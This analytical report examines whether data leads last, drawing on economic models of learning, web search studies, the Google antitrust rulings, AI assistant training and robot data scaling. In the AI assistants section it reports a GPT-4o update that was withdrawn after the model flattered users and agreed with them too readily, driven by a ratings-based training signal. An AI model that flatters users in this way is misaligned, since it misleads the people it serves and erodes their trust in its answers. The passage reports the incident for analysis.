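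Who benefits depends on what buyers will accept. The new method lets the follower into the market if warehouses need 99%, but only the leader if they need 99.9%. In that case, the leader can start collecting revenue and deployment data while the follower is still running trials. Tucker and colleagues add that big companies often profit more from the same improvement, since a 5% rise in use is worth more to a company with more users. They don't claim that these advantages always outweigh the access effect, and their argument assumes that everyone has the same algorithms.

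### What the sceptics concede

The sceptics make an exception for rare events. Hagiu and Wright's examples are a dust storm for a driverless car and an unusual query for a search engine. Records of such events stay useful for longer, and a product may need an enormous amount of use before its developer has enough of them. Casado and Lauten accept that this can protect the first company to collect them, especially in safety-critical work, where an error can kill someone. They also accept that a slightly better cancer test could be used more and so gather more data, though they have seen few such loops in practice. Since warehouse robots already have to be very reliable, these exceptions could cover much of robotics.

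Exclusive data sources are another exception. Casado and Lauten cite the credit-reporting companies Equifax and Experian, which have dominated their markets for decades, and customers such as governments that are reluctant to give sensitive data to more than one supplier.

A model trained on data about one customer's needs can also beat a better general model. In June 2026 Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* described how the hedge fund Bridgewater trained an open-weight model to sort documents as its investors would. Labels from outside contractors were often wrong, so Bridgewater's experts rechecked the examples on which the model and the labels disagreed. The finished model averaged 84.7% accuracy over six tasks, against 78.2% for the best general model tested, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies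 as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bridgewater's staff wrote the account, and Thinking Machines sells the training tool they used, so both had an interest in the result. Still, a general model would plausibly struggle here, because the right answer is whatever Bridgewater's investors think it is. For the same reason, the labels may be little use to another fund, and the advantage belongs to Bridgewater, not the developer of the underlying model.

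### The reply: robots have no internet to scrape

Those who expect data leads to last can accept most of what happened to BloombergGPT but deny that it applies to robots, because the web has no collection of robot movements comparable to its financial text. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg estimates that the data used to train large vision-language models would take on the order of 100,000 years to read and view. One way he considers for robots to catch up is collecting data while they do paid work.

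Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also works with Ambi Robotics, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. Ambi's machines have recorded 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million packages, and Goldberg thinks this is enough to close the gap for a practical subclass of robot skills. Those hours add up to about 23 years, roughly 1/4,400 of the 100,000 years.

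The comparison shows that robot data is scarce, but not that a lead in it will last. To catch Ambi, a rival has to match 23 years of robot time, not 100,000. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record that much in ten days, if their work were equally varied. Finding customers for a thousand robots is the hard part, and China's state-backed orders could give its companies a real advantage there.

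## Economic models of when a data lead lasts

A follower can sell below cost to win customers and learn from them. In the formal model in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), whether the follower can overtake the leader this way depends on how much it has left to learn and how long it can wait for a profit. The model underlies their advice to managers, and their 2020 working paper of the same title contains the derivations.

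### How a follower can overtake

In the model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over infinitely many periods. Before any learning, the incumbent's product is worth s_I to a customer and the entrant's is worth s_E. Learning adds f_I to the incumbent's product and f_E to the entrant's. Each amount depends on how many periods that firm has already served customers; it never falls, and it eventually reaches a ceiling. The firms have equal costs and set new prices each period. All customers choose the better deal, so one firm serves the whole market.

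Once both firms have learned all they can, the entrant wins if

s_E + f_E(max) ≥ s_I + f_I(max)

By then it doesn't matter who started with more data. Before that, a firm may accept a loss in order to have a better product later. How large a loss it accepts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a profit of 1 in the next period. The winner is the firm whose product would offer the higher total discounted value if that firm kept winning. This total is the product's value in the current period, plus δ times its value in the next period, plus δ² times its value in the one after that, and so on.

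Suppose the incumbent has reached its ceiling and offers a product worth 14 to customers in every period. The entrant's product would be worth 10 in the first period, 13 in the second, and 15 from the third on. If the incumbent prices at cost, the entrant must sell at 4 below cost in the first period and 1 below cost in the second to compete. From the third period on, it can charge 1 above cost.

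| | First period | Second period | All later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's value | 14 | 14 | 14 each | |
| Entrant's value | 10 | 13 | 15 each | |
| Entrant's discounted advantage, δ = 0.9 | −4 | −0.9 | +8.1 | +3.2 |
| Entrant's discounted advantage, δ = 0.8 | −4 | −0.8 | +3.2 | −1.6 |

The entrant wins at δ = 0.9 and loses at δ = 0.8. The break-even point is about 0.85.

Hagiu and Wright write the general condition as s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ measures the incumbent's advantage from past and future learning. To check the example against it, let both products be worth 10 before any learning. Learning then adds 4 to the incumbent's product, and 0, then 3, then 5 to the entrant's. Their formula becomes

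Δ = 4 − (1 − δ)(3δ + 5δ²) − 5δ³

This gives −0.32 at δ = 0.9 and +0.32 at δ = 0.8. Since s_E − s_I is zero, the entrant again wins at 0.9 and loses at 0.8. The numbers are smaller than the totals in the table because the formula multiplies everything by 1 − δ.

If a period lasts a year, the break-even δ corresponds to a return of about 17.5% a year, so investors who require 10% would fund this entrant but those who require 25% would not. If each round of learning takes two years, δ at 10% a year falls to about 0.83, which is below break-even, and the entrant loses. Slow learning therefore protects an incumbent that has already finished learning. For a robot maker, a round includes labelling the records, retraining the policy and persuading customers to accept the update.

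The feedback loop is strong in this model, since whoever wins one period wins every later one. But the entrant can still take the market despite the incumbent's data, if its product will eventually be better and someone covers its early losses. This is riskier in practice, because both firms in the model know both learning curves perfectly. If investors expected the entrant to reach 15 and it got stuck at 14, they would never recover the first two periods' losses.

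The entrant also needs to be able to cut its price. If both products had to be free, customers would choose the incumbent's 14 over the entrant's 10, and the entrant would lose no matter how patient its investors were.

Hagiu and Wright also look at two firms that share an S-shaped learning curve, which is flat at first, then steep until it reaches a ceiling. If both firms are still on the flat part, an advance that brings them closer to the steep part helps the leader, because it will benefit from its advantage sooner. If both are on the steep part, an advance that brings them closer to the ceiling helps the follower, because the leader's advantage will end sooner. A large public dataset of robot movements could help whoever is ahead if robots have barely started to learn from use, but help the others if robots have nearly finished learning.

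### Pooled learning, personal learning and network effects

The same firm wins whether its product improves through across-user or within-user learning, but its profit can differ a lot. In the example with δ = 0.8, the incumbent keeps the market. With across-user learning, the entrant would price up to 2.4 below cost to win customers for one period. The incumbent can therefore charge only 1.6 above cost, and it earns discounted profits of 8.

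With within-user learning, they come to only 1.6. After two periods with the entrant, a customer who switched would have a product that suited them better than the incumbent's, so the incumbent has to compensate that customer for staying. With across-user learning it doesn't have to, because one customer's switch would barely improve the entrant's product. Hagiu and Wright conclude that positions built on pooled data should be easier to defend.

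In the models so far, customers have no reason to care what other customers choose, so there is no network effect of the kind that protects a telephone system. One can arise if the product keeps improving after purchase, as a connected robot might. Buyers then prefer the brand they expect others to buy, since it will improve the most.

It can also arise when a product has both kinds of learning, even if the product is free and users can switch at any time. Suppose two free services start with no data. Pooled learning will add 3 to a service's value once everyone has used it, and a user's own history will add 2. Anyone who starts on the service that others abandon must either stay and miss the pooled learning or switch and rebuild their history. If everyone expects one service to win, its rival must be better by 1.8 at δ = 0.9 to be sure of attracting them. Without either kind of learning,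 any advantage would be enough.

Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, doubt that expectations about how many customers a firm will have matter much for consumer products, because few users understand how other people's data improves what they use. Companies buying equipment may think further ahead. A factory manager choosing robots that will last ten years has good reason to ask which maker will have the most customers.

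### Why forced data sharing can backfire

A government could try to help the entrant by making the incumbent share its data. But an entrant that expects free data has less reason to cut prices to get its own.

Suppose that one period of learning adds 4 to the value of either firm's product, and that only the incumbent has had it. The incumbent's product is worth 14, and the entrant's is worth 12 now and would be worth 16 after learning. Without a sharing rule, and with δ at 0.9, the entrant sells at 2 below cost and wins immediately. If the law instead requires the incumbent to share its data with the entrant at the end of the first period, the entrant has no reason to sell at a loss, so the incumbent keeps the market for that period and charges 2 above cost. Customers are 2 worse off in that period than without the rule, and they gain nothing later because the entrant takes over from the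 second period either way.

The data-sharing rule would help customers if the entrant's product were only slightly better before learning, say by 0.1. Such an entrant couldn't win without the data, and its threat to cut prices would do little to restrain the incumbent. In the model, sharing hurts customers only when the entrant is strong enough to compete hard without help, but not so strong that it would win at once even while waiting for free data.

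Privacy rules that slow down learning from new customers also unintentionally favor an incumbent that has finished learning over a follower that still needs to learn.

### When small leads grow

Other economists have built models in which a small lead tends to grow. Their results depend on assumptions that leave the follower with fewer ways to catch up.

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, study learning by doing in a market where two firms compete for a series of buyers with different tastes. They call it "increasing dominance" when the firm that is ahead is more likely to make the next sale. They prove that this happens if the discount factor δ is close enough to either 0 or 1, but construct examples in which it doesn't. Their result depends on both firms having the same learning curve. Hagiu and Wright show that the pattern can break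 down when the follower has more to learn, as in the worked example.

Increasing dominance also may not last. Prüfer and Schottmüller point out in *Competing with Big Data* (2021) that costs in such models eventually stop falling. Some buyers always prefer the trailing firm, so it keeps selling and learning until its costs are as low as the leader's. The two then share the market equally. Large fixed costs can prevent this by driving the trailing firm out first, and Cabral and Riordan base a theory of predatory pricing on that possibility.

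Prüfer and Schottmüller's own model produces market tipping, in which a market with two competitors moves towards monopoly. The firms take turns to invest in quality, and the better product attracts more users. Improving quality by an amount x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ reflects how hard it is to improve the product, and α reflects how much user data helps. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.4 and the leader has 75% of users. An improvement of 0.5 then costs the leader 0.175 and the follower 0.275, or 57% more. The leader therefore improves its product more, gains users and widens its cost advantage.

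Given enough time, almost any initial difference in quality leads one firm to dominate. With these values of γ and α and 30 rounds of investment, both firms keep competing throughout only if the starting difference falls within a range less than 0.13 wide, on a scale 2 units wide. The winner can then almost stop improving its product, because the loser knows the winner could match any effort at lower cost.

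Tipping depends on the assumption that quality has no ceiling, so that user data never stops making improvements cheaper. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that with a ceiling, the follower could catch up much as it does in models of learning by doing. They also assume that revenue per user is fixed, as it roughly is for a service funded by advertising, so the follower can't win users back by cutting prices.

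Whether robot performance has a ceiling depends on what customers will pay for. A robot's success rate at picking can't exceed 100%, but Tucker and colleagues' measure, the average number of successes before a failure, has no upper limit. The range of jobs one robot can do might also keep growing for decades. But a warehouse whose robots stop once a month may pay little extra for robots that stop once a year. Tipping seems more plausible for general-purpose robots than for machines that only sort parcels.

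Forced sharing works better in this model than in Hagiu and Wright's. If both firms have everyone's data, improvement costs them the same, so a lead in users no longer makes the next improvement cheaper. The model also has no price competition for the rule to weaken. Still, society may not gain overall, since two firms are now paying for similar research.

Prüfer and Schottmüller also show that a firm that dominates one market may enter a second and take it over if data from the first makes it cheaper to improve a product in the second. The hope that China's lead in electric cars will carry over to humanoids follows the same reasoning. It requires the driving data to be useful for humanoids, and XPeng's reuse of its navigation algorithms is only weak evidence of that.

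These models leave out one cost of learning, which is that a firm may have to try things that turn out badly. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, include it. Two firms repeatedly choose among versions of a service without knowing which version users like best, and each sees only its own users' reactions. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the problem resembles a gambler's search for the machine that pays best.)

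*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* by Aridor, Liu and colleagues (2019), an earlier paper on the simulations, describes a set of runs in which one of ten versions satisfied 70% of users and each of the others satisfied 50%. New users went to whichever firm had satisfied more of its last 100 users. A firm that experimented could look worse for a while, lose users and be left with too few to learn from, which the researchers call a "death spiral". When one firm started with slightly more data, the difference often grew into a large gap in market share.

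This result assumes that every user goes to the firm that looks better at that moment, even if the difference is tiny. When enough users chose at random, the firm with the better learning method usually won. The firms also can't cut prices to keep users while they experiment. Real warehouse operators switch less readily, since replacing a fleet of robots takes time and money. But the simulations show a gap in the sceptics' argument. Even if a study finds that a little extra data barely improves an algorithm by itself, that data could still matter a great deal if it determines which firm gets the next thousand customers.

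### Leads that grow and then shrink

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes a market of many small firms, none of which can influence prices, that use data to predict changing conditions such as demand. Better predictions improve a firm's goods, which makes it worth producing more, and production generates more data. While a firm has little data, this loop can outweigh diminishing returns. Firms with the least data may stay small for a long time, and some must lose money before they can make a profit. Under other assumptions in the same model, diminishing returns are stronger from the start, and firms with little data do not get stuck at a small size.

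In either case, diminishing returns dominate in the long run, because a prediction error can't fall below zero. Farboodi and Veldkamp define a firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, so that the average squared error in its forecast is 1/Ω. Raising Ω from 1 to 10 cuts this error by 0.9, while raising it from 10 to 100 cuts it by only another 0.09. They make an exception for data used in research and development, which can sustain growth. Records of dropped parcels might fall under this exception if they lead engineers to invent a better gripper, but not if they are only used to fine-tune the existing robot's aim.

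Knowledge also goes out of date, and a firm with more of it loses a larger fraction. In each period the fraction lost is

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

where ρ measures how far present conditions carry over into the next period and σ² measures the size of new changes. With ρ at 1 and σ² at 0.1, a leader with Ω = 10 loses half its knowledge, while a follower with Ω = 1 loses about 9%. If neither collects anything new, the leader goes from knowing 10 times as much to knowing 5.5 times as much in a single period. This supports Casado and Lauten's complaint that a large collection of records is expensive to keep current. It matters less where conditions hardly change, as they might for a robot that always handles the same battery connector.

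Konishi (2026), in *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, adds firm entry and exit to Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. In this model, as firms in general get better at using data, the largest ones first gain market share and then lose it because of diminishing returns.

Better algorithms can similarly either strengthen or weaken a data lead, according to Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*. When data is scarce and methods are crude, a better method makes each extra record more valuable, which favours whoever has more records. When data is plentiful and methods are advanced, a better method makes extra records less valuable, and a rival with less data can use it to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, a firm makes predictions from a single measurement. A better method starts to reduce the value of extra records at about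 170 records if the measurement explains a tenth of the variation in the outcome, and at three records if it explains half.

Robot policies are much more complicated, so the numbers don't apply to them, but the pattern might. Better methods helped general models overtake BloombergGPT when financial text was plentiful. But if robotics is still short of both data and good methods, similar progress could at first help the robot makers with the most data. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes add in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* that without good enough AI, more raw data can make a firm worse off.

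### When the rivals are countries

All these models are about firms, and countries differ from firms in ways that affect the results. Within a country, individual companies set prices, take the early losses and collect the later profits, and each considers only its own profit. Suppose the entrant in the worked example is one of several Chinese robot makers, and the others can learn from its work. It would bear the losses of 4 and 1, while competition from the others might wipe out the later profit of 1 per period. It could therefore decide not to compete, even if winning would be worthwhile for the country as a whole.

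A state subsidy can change that decision. Even without domestic imitators, the entrant loses at δ = 0.8, but a payment of slightly more than 1.6 in the first period would let it win. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the subsidy is a bad use of money because competition already picks the firm that creates more value over time. It could still make sense if other domestic firms learn from the winner. A government may also be more patient than private investors, and at δ = 0.9 it would consider the same losses worthwhile. The incumbent's government could also pay a subsidy.

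Whether having many firms strengthens or weakens a country's data lead depends on whether they share their data. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, observe that any number of firms can use the same data at once, and give driving data as an example. A country could therefore let every robot maker learn from every robot. If the makers keep their records to themselves, however, the national total is a poor guide to how much any of them can learn. China has a nine-to-one lead over the United States in new factory robots, so nine Chinese makers with equal shares would each have about as many robots to learn from as a single American maker that supplied its whole home market.

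Companies have reasons not to share data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a firm that sells data loses part of its benefit, for instance because competitors get stronger. China's training programme for humanoid robots encourages consortia to share their models, which might overcome this reluctance. But Hagiu and Wright's analysis suggests that makers that expect to receive others' results have less reason to cut prices to win their own customers. Workplace quotas reduce this problem because robots are deployed even without price cuts.

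Governments can also keep a losing firm in business. Tipping and death spirals happen because users leave the trailing firm, but if each country keeps out the other's robots, the weaker makers still have customers at home. If learning has a limit, they should eventually catch up, like the trailing firm in Cabral and Riordan's model. If it has no limit, makers in the country that deploys more robots could keep improving faster indefinitely. China's larger deployment would matter most in this second case.

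Guaranteed customers may also make firms more willing to experiment. Aridor and colleagues find that firms given some users regardless of performance can adopt better learning methods, because a failed experiment no longer drives away all their users. State-backed orders could have the same effect on Chinese humanoid makers. But a maker may feel little pressure to learn from its robots' failures if its customers have to take the robots anyway.

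## Search engines and AI assistants: how much extra usage data helps

The best measurements of how much extra usage data helps come from web search. A search engine logs each query and the result the user clicked. If people keep skipping the first result and clicking the third, the engine can move the third one up. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so it collects far more clicks than any rival, and economists and courts have argued for years about how much that helps.

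### What Bing learned from new queries

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing, Google's main rival in the United States. They sampled 43,991 search terms that didn't appear in Bing's records between January 2021 and January 2022, then tracked every search for them over the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

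The researchers compared each query with itself at an earlier stage, because comparing common queries with rare ones would have been misleading. A query like "facebook.com", for example, is both common and easy. But what people want from the same query also changes over time. Someone who searches for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while someone who searches a week later may only want the date. Click-through rates drifted down over time, but they rose when Bing changed its top result. The researchers counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from a different top result. This works if extra data affects clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order.

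Their estimates give the curve

click-through rate = 0.181 + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

where n is the number of earlier searches for the same query. Because the exponent is so close to zero, the curve is almost logarithmic, and each doubling of n adds roughly half a percentage point. Going from one search to two therefore helps nearly as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Allcott and colleagues predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one more click on the top result in every 77 searches. They warn that this part of their work needs strong assumptions and is more speculative than the rest. They studied only new queries, few of which ever became popular, so they had to extrapolate to popular queries. They also left out of their main estimate what an engine learns about one query from another, but got similar results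 when they included it.

The researchers then simulated what would happen to the market if Google had to share its data. Google's share of American desktop searches stayed at 88.9%. Bing's results improved only a little, and users seemed to care only moderately about the improvement. In an experiment with 2,354 people, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the participants who had agreed to try Bing. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points. This could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of 9 points.

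Trying Bing mattered much more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they could later choose freely. Much of Google's long dominance therefore seems to depend on people never trying the alternative, which makes it weak evidence that data protects a lead in capability.

### Rare queries and personal histories

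*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct experiment at Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries using different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of these queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

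For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Each rare query came up about once a week on average, but together these queries made up 74% of traffic.

The experiment may exaggerate how much rare queries suffer from a loss of data. To simulate a smaller dataset, Cliqz reduced each link's click count by the same proportion and rounded down. A link with a single click therefore lost it even when Cliqz kept 90% of its data, whereas deleting 10% of all clicks at random would have spared most such links. Klein and colleagues argue that their results are instead conservative, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. They also can't say whether more data would have brought Cliqz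 level with Google. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was going out of business.

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, a study by He, Kannan and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, suggests how popular queries can help a search engine answer rare ones. People word the same request in many ways, and a search engine can link the versions when they lead to clicks on the same pages. When the researchers grouped queries this way, 1.1 billion rare queries expressed only about a tenth as many different intentions. More data produced more of these links, so an engine with many users can draw on a common query's history to answer a rare wording of the same request.

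Personal histories could make scale even more valuable. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found in Yahoo data that a search engine learns more efficiently across users when it has more data on each one. A study that ignores this effect may underestimate a large company's advantage. Klein and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect the effect, because Cliqz's selling point was privacy and the results they tested weren't personalised.

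### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies' measurements are close. He and colleagues found that click-through rates rose by about 2 percentage points as a query went from 300 searches to 1,900, and Allcott and colleagues calculate a rise of 1.5 points over the same range from their Bing curve. Between the first search and the 5,000th, Schäfer and Sapi found a rise of 3 to 5 points, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve. So Allcott and colleagues, who expect the least from data sharing, didn't find unusually low returns to data.

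Much of the disagreement arises because Allcott and colleagues asked what Google's data would do for a company that already had a great deal of its own, while Klein and colleagues studied a company that had little. Suppose Google has seen a query 10,000 times, Bing 1,000 times and a start-up 10 times. On the Bing curve, Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate for that query by 2 points and the start-up's by 5.3.

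Whether a query counts as rare also depends on whose searches are counted. Klein and colleagues ranked queries by one week of searches from Cliqz's relatively small group of users. Many queries that were new to Cliqz would already have appeared in Bing's records. In a year of Bing's records, queries with fewer than 100 searches accounted for 38.7% of traffic.

A small gain can also be a large part of the difference between competitors. He and colleagues give the example of two established engines with click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries, and a newcomer that could reach 60% without usage data. An improvement of 2 or 3 points would close 20% to 30% of the gap. By the same reasoning, 1.3 points might matter a good deal to engineers comparing Bing with Google, even if it didn't persuade many people to switch.

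The search studies partly support both sides of the wider debate. A follower can match the leader on common requests with a modest amount of data. The leader's advantage lasts much longer on rare requests, and no study has found where it ends. But better results attract few new users, at least in the American desktop market, so the feedback loop is weaker than the returns to data alone suggest.

Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in China involving a smaller search engine that had been using the market leader's data to improve its search suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types. When researchers removed this access for some users, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%. Unlike Cliqz, the smaller engine could adjust its algorithm after losing the data, so the figure reflects some of its ability to compensate for the loss.

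### The case against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He gave user data a larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. He noted that Bing would need more than 17 years to gather as much user data as Google gathers in 13 months. He also cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% of which appeared only on Google and fewer than 5% only on Bing. Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers brought it more queries, which helped improve its results and earned it money for further payments.

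The ruling also contains evidence that quality has a limited effect on where people search. Allcott and colleagues point out that Google's internal experiments suggested it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. That weakens the case that better results lead to more use, but it doesn't contradict Mehta's finding that more use leads to better results.

In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index and some of its data on users' behaviour with qualifying competitors. Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, October 2026). The two sides jointly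 asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the original order. Google says the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what Mehta intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

Europe has written more detailed rules. In July 2026 the European Commission set binding terms for sharing Google's search data, which it announced in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). AI chatbots that search the web can qualify for the data too. The trade news site PPC Land reports that Google's own method of protecting users' privacy had removed almost every rare search from the data it offered. If Klein and colleagues are right, those were the records small competitors needed most. The new terms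 give rivals fresher and more detailed data, subject to contracts and audits, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it.

Google challenged the order in late September and asked an EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If the order stands, it could be the first large test of how much a leader's data helps much smaller rivals. The Bing study suggests that the smaller rivals' results would improve more than Bing's would, but that they would still struggle to win users without some way of getting people to try them.

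### Longer records and older records

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined how more data affected Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon accumulated a longer history of its sales, though each extra week helped less. Adding more products in the same category did little to improve forecasts.

A company that starts first has data its rivals can't go back and record, such as last year's sales, but that data loses value as it ages. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) measured how fast text from the discussion site Reddit loses value. They trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of text from one period and tested how well it predicted the next word in later discussions. Then they worked out how much text from the later period would have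 given the same result. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text had lost half its value.

| Topic of discussion | Years for text to lose half its value |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 |
| Films | 26.5 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |

The decline isn't always smooth. Political discussions from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the next American presidential campaign began. The figures come from a small model and a modest amount of text, so they might differ for today's much larger models.

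Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove in *Time and the Value of Data* that even an infinite amount of outdated data can be worth no more than a limited amount of current data. In some cases, adding old records makes a model less accurate. They suggest this is one reason an earlier study by Chiou and Tucker found little benefit from keeping old search logs.

Because data loses value as it ages, a follower can nearly catch up with a company that started earlier, but only if it now collects about as much data. Suppose two companies collect the same amount every year, one of them has been doing so for decades, and data loses half its value every three years. The newcomer's collection will be worth half as much as the veteran's after three years and three-quarters as much after six. But if the veteran has nine times as many users, and so collects nine times as much data each year, its collection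 will always be worth at least nine times as much as the newcomer's.

### What AI assistants learn from use

AI assistants produce huge amounts of usage data, but most of it is harder to interpret than a click on a search result. A person who stops replying to a chatbot may have found the answer or given up. To judge whether an answer helped, developers can use ratings, choices between two answers, and signs such as whether the person had to rephrase the question. Coding assistants provide clearer evidence, because their developers can check whether the programmer kept the suggested code and whether it passed its tests.

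Companies can't train on all the usage data they receive. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but the change didn't cover business customers. OpenAI also excludes business customers' data from training by default.

Training on usage data can also make an assistant worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal, which had kept the flattery in check. People sometimes rate an answer highly because they like hearing it, and collecting more such ratings wouldn't have corrected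 that.

The coding tool Cursor gives a more encouraging example. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) the company described how it retrained the model on live use. In a simplified version of the method, a suggestion earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts it and loses 0.25 if not. Making no suggestion earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score is

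0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The training discourages suggestions with less than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so old logs are of limited use. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release each new version and gather enough data for the next step. Tab was handling 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. A rival with a tenth of the traffic would need 20 hours to collect that many, if each step required them all. It could still improve, but more slowly. Cursor didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on less traffic, so its results don't show how much of the gain depended on scale.

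Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of extra preference data more directly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on difficult questions from the same site. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent. It won 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix and 49.9% when it made up 70%.

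So most of the gain came from the first portion. The model also didn't improve on a general test of knowledge, which suggests it had learned to give the answers Arena users prefer to the kinds of questions they ask. That skill is valuable to a company selling a chatbot, but it isn't a general lead in capability. The study bears on competition because access to the data was unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with both companies.

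A large audience, with the usage data it provides, evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will have the best model. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, far more than Claude had at the time. Yet in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

This is a rough test, partly because the user count is a year older than the ranking. A company with fewer users can have better data, since a million people asking for recipes may teach a model less than a few thousand programmers correcting its code. The companies also differ in computing power and research methods, either of which could hide a real benefit from usage data. And the ranking covers general problem-solving, whereas Cursor and Singh and colleagues measured gains in giving particular users what they wanted. A fairer test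 would compare how many usable records each company has for a type of work with how fast its models improve at that work, but the companies don't publish those numbers.

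## Robots: what more data buys, and whether it must come from deployment

Robot developers have been more open than the companies behind AI assistants about how much their systems improve with more data. Several have trained the same system on different amounts of data and reported how well each version worked, and some have compared data from deployed robots with data from other sources.

### Returns to robot data

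One of the largest comparisons is in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the research team of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. It describes a robot policy with two main parts. A planner uses camera images and an instruction to predict how the scene should look over the next 1.7 seconds, and an action model converts that prediction into arm movements. AgiBot trained the planner on 39,000 hours of video and the action model on 32,000 hours of robot recordings. It then trained them together on either 300, 1,200, 5,000 or 30,000 hours of recordings that combined video, movements and instructions.

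Each version made ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, on two types of robot. The tasks ranged from picking up an apple to unzipping a pencil case. The rooms, lighting and objects were new to the system, and AgiBot did not train it on the test tasks.

| Hours of joint training | Success, main robot | Gain per doubling | Success, second robot | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | | 13.4% | |
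| 1,200 | 22.6% | 2.8 points | 21.0% | 3.8 points |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 2.3 points | 23.5% | 1.2 points |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 6.5 points | 31.1% | 2.9 points |

On the main robot, doubling the data helped more at the end of the range than at the start, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Computing power may explain part of this, because AgiBot trained each version until it had gone through its data once or the computing budget ran out, so versions with more data could train for longer. The second robot, which supplied less than 2% of the data, didn't show the same pattern. Even the 300-hour version started from parts already trained on tens of thousands of hours of data. The results are good evidence that more data still helped at 30,000 hours, but weak evidence that the gain from each doubling was growing.

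Each doubling also takes more new data than the last. Going from 300 hours to 600 takes 300 more hours, while going from 30,000 to 60,000 takes 30,000 more. If every doubling raises the success rate by the same amount, a follower that collects data as fast as the leader will gradually close the gap. But a follower that always has a ninth as much data will stay 3.2 doublings behind. At the main robot's average gain of 4.1 points per doubling, its success rate would stay about 13 points lower until the leader's neared its ceiling.

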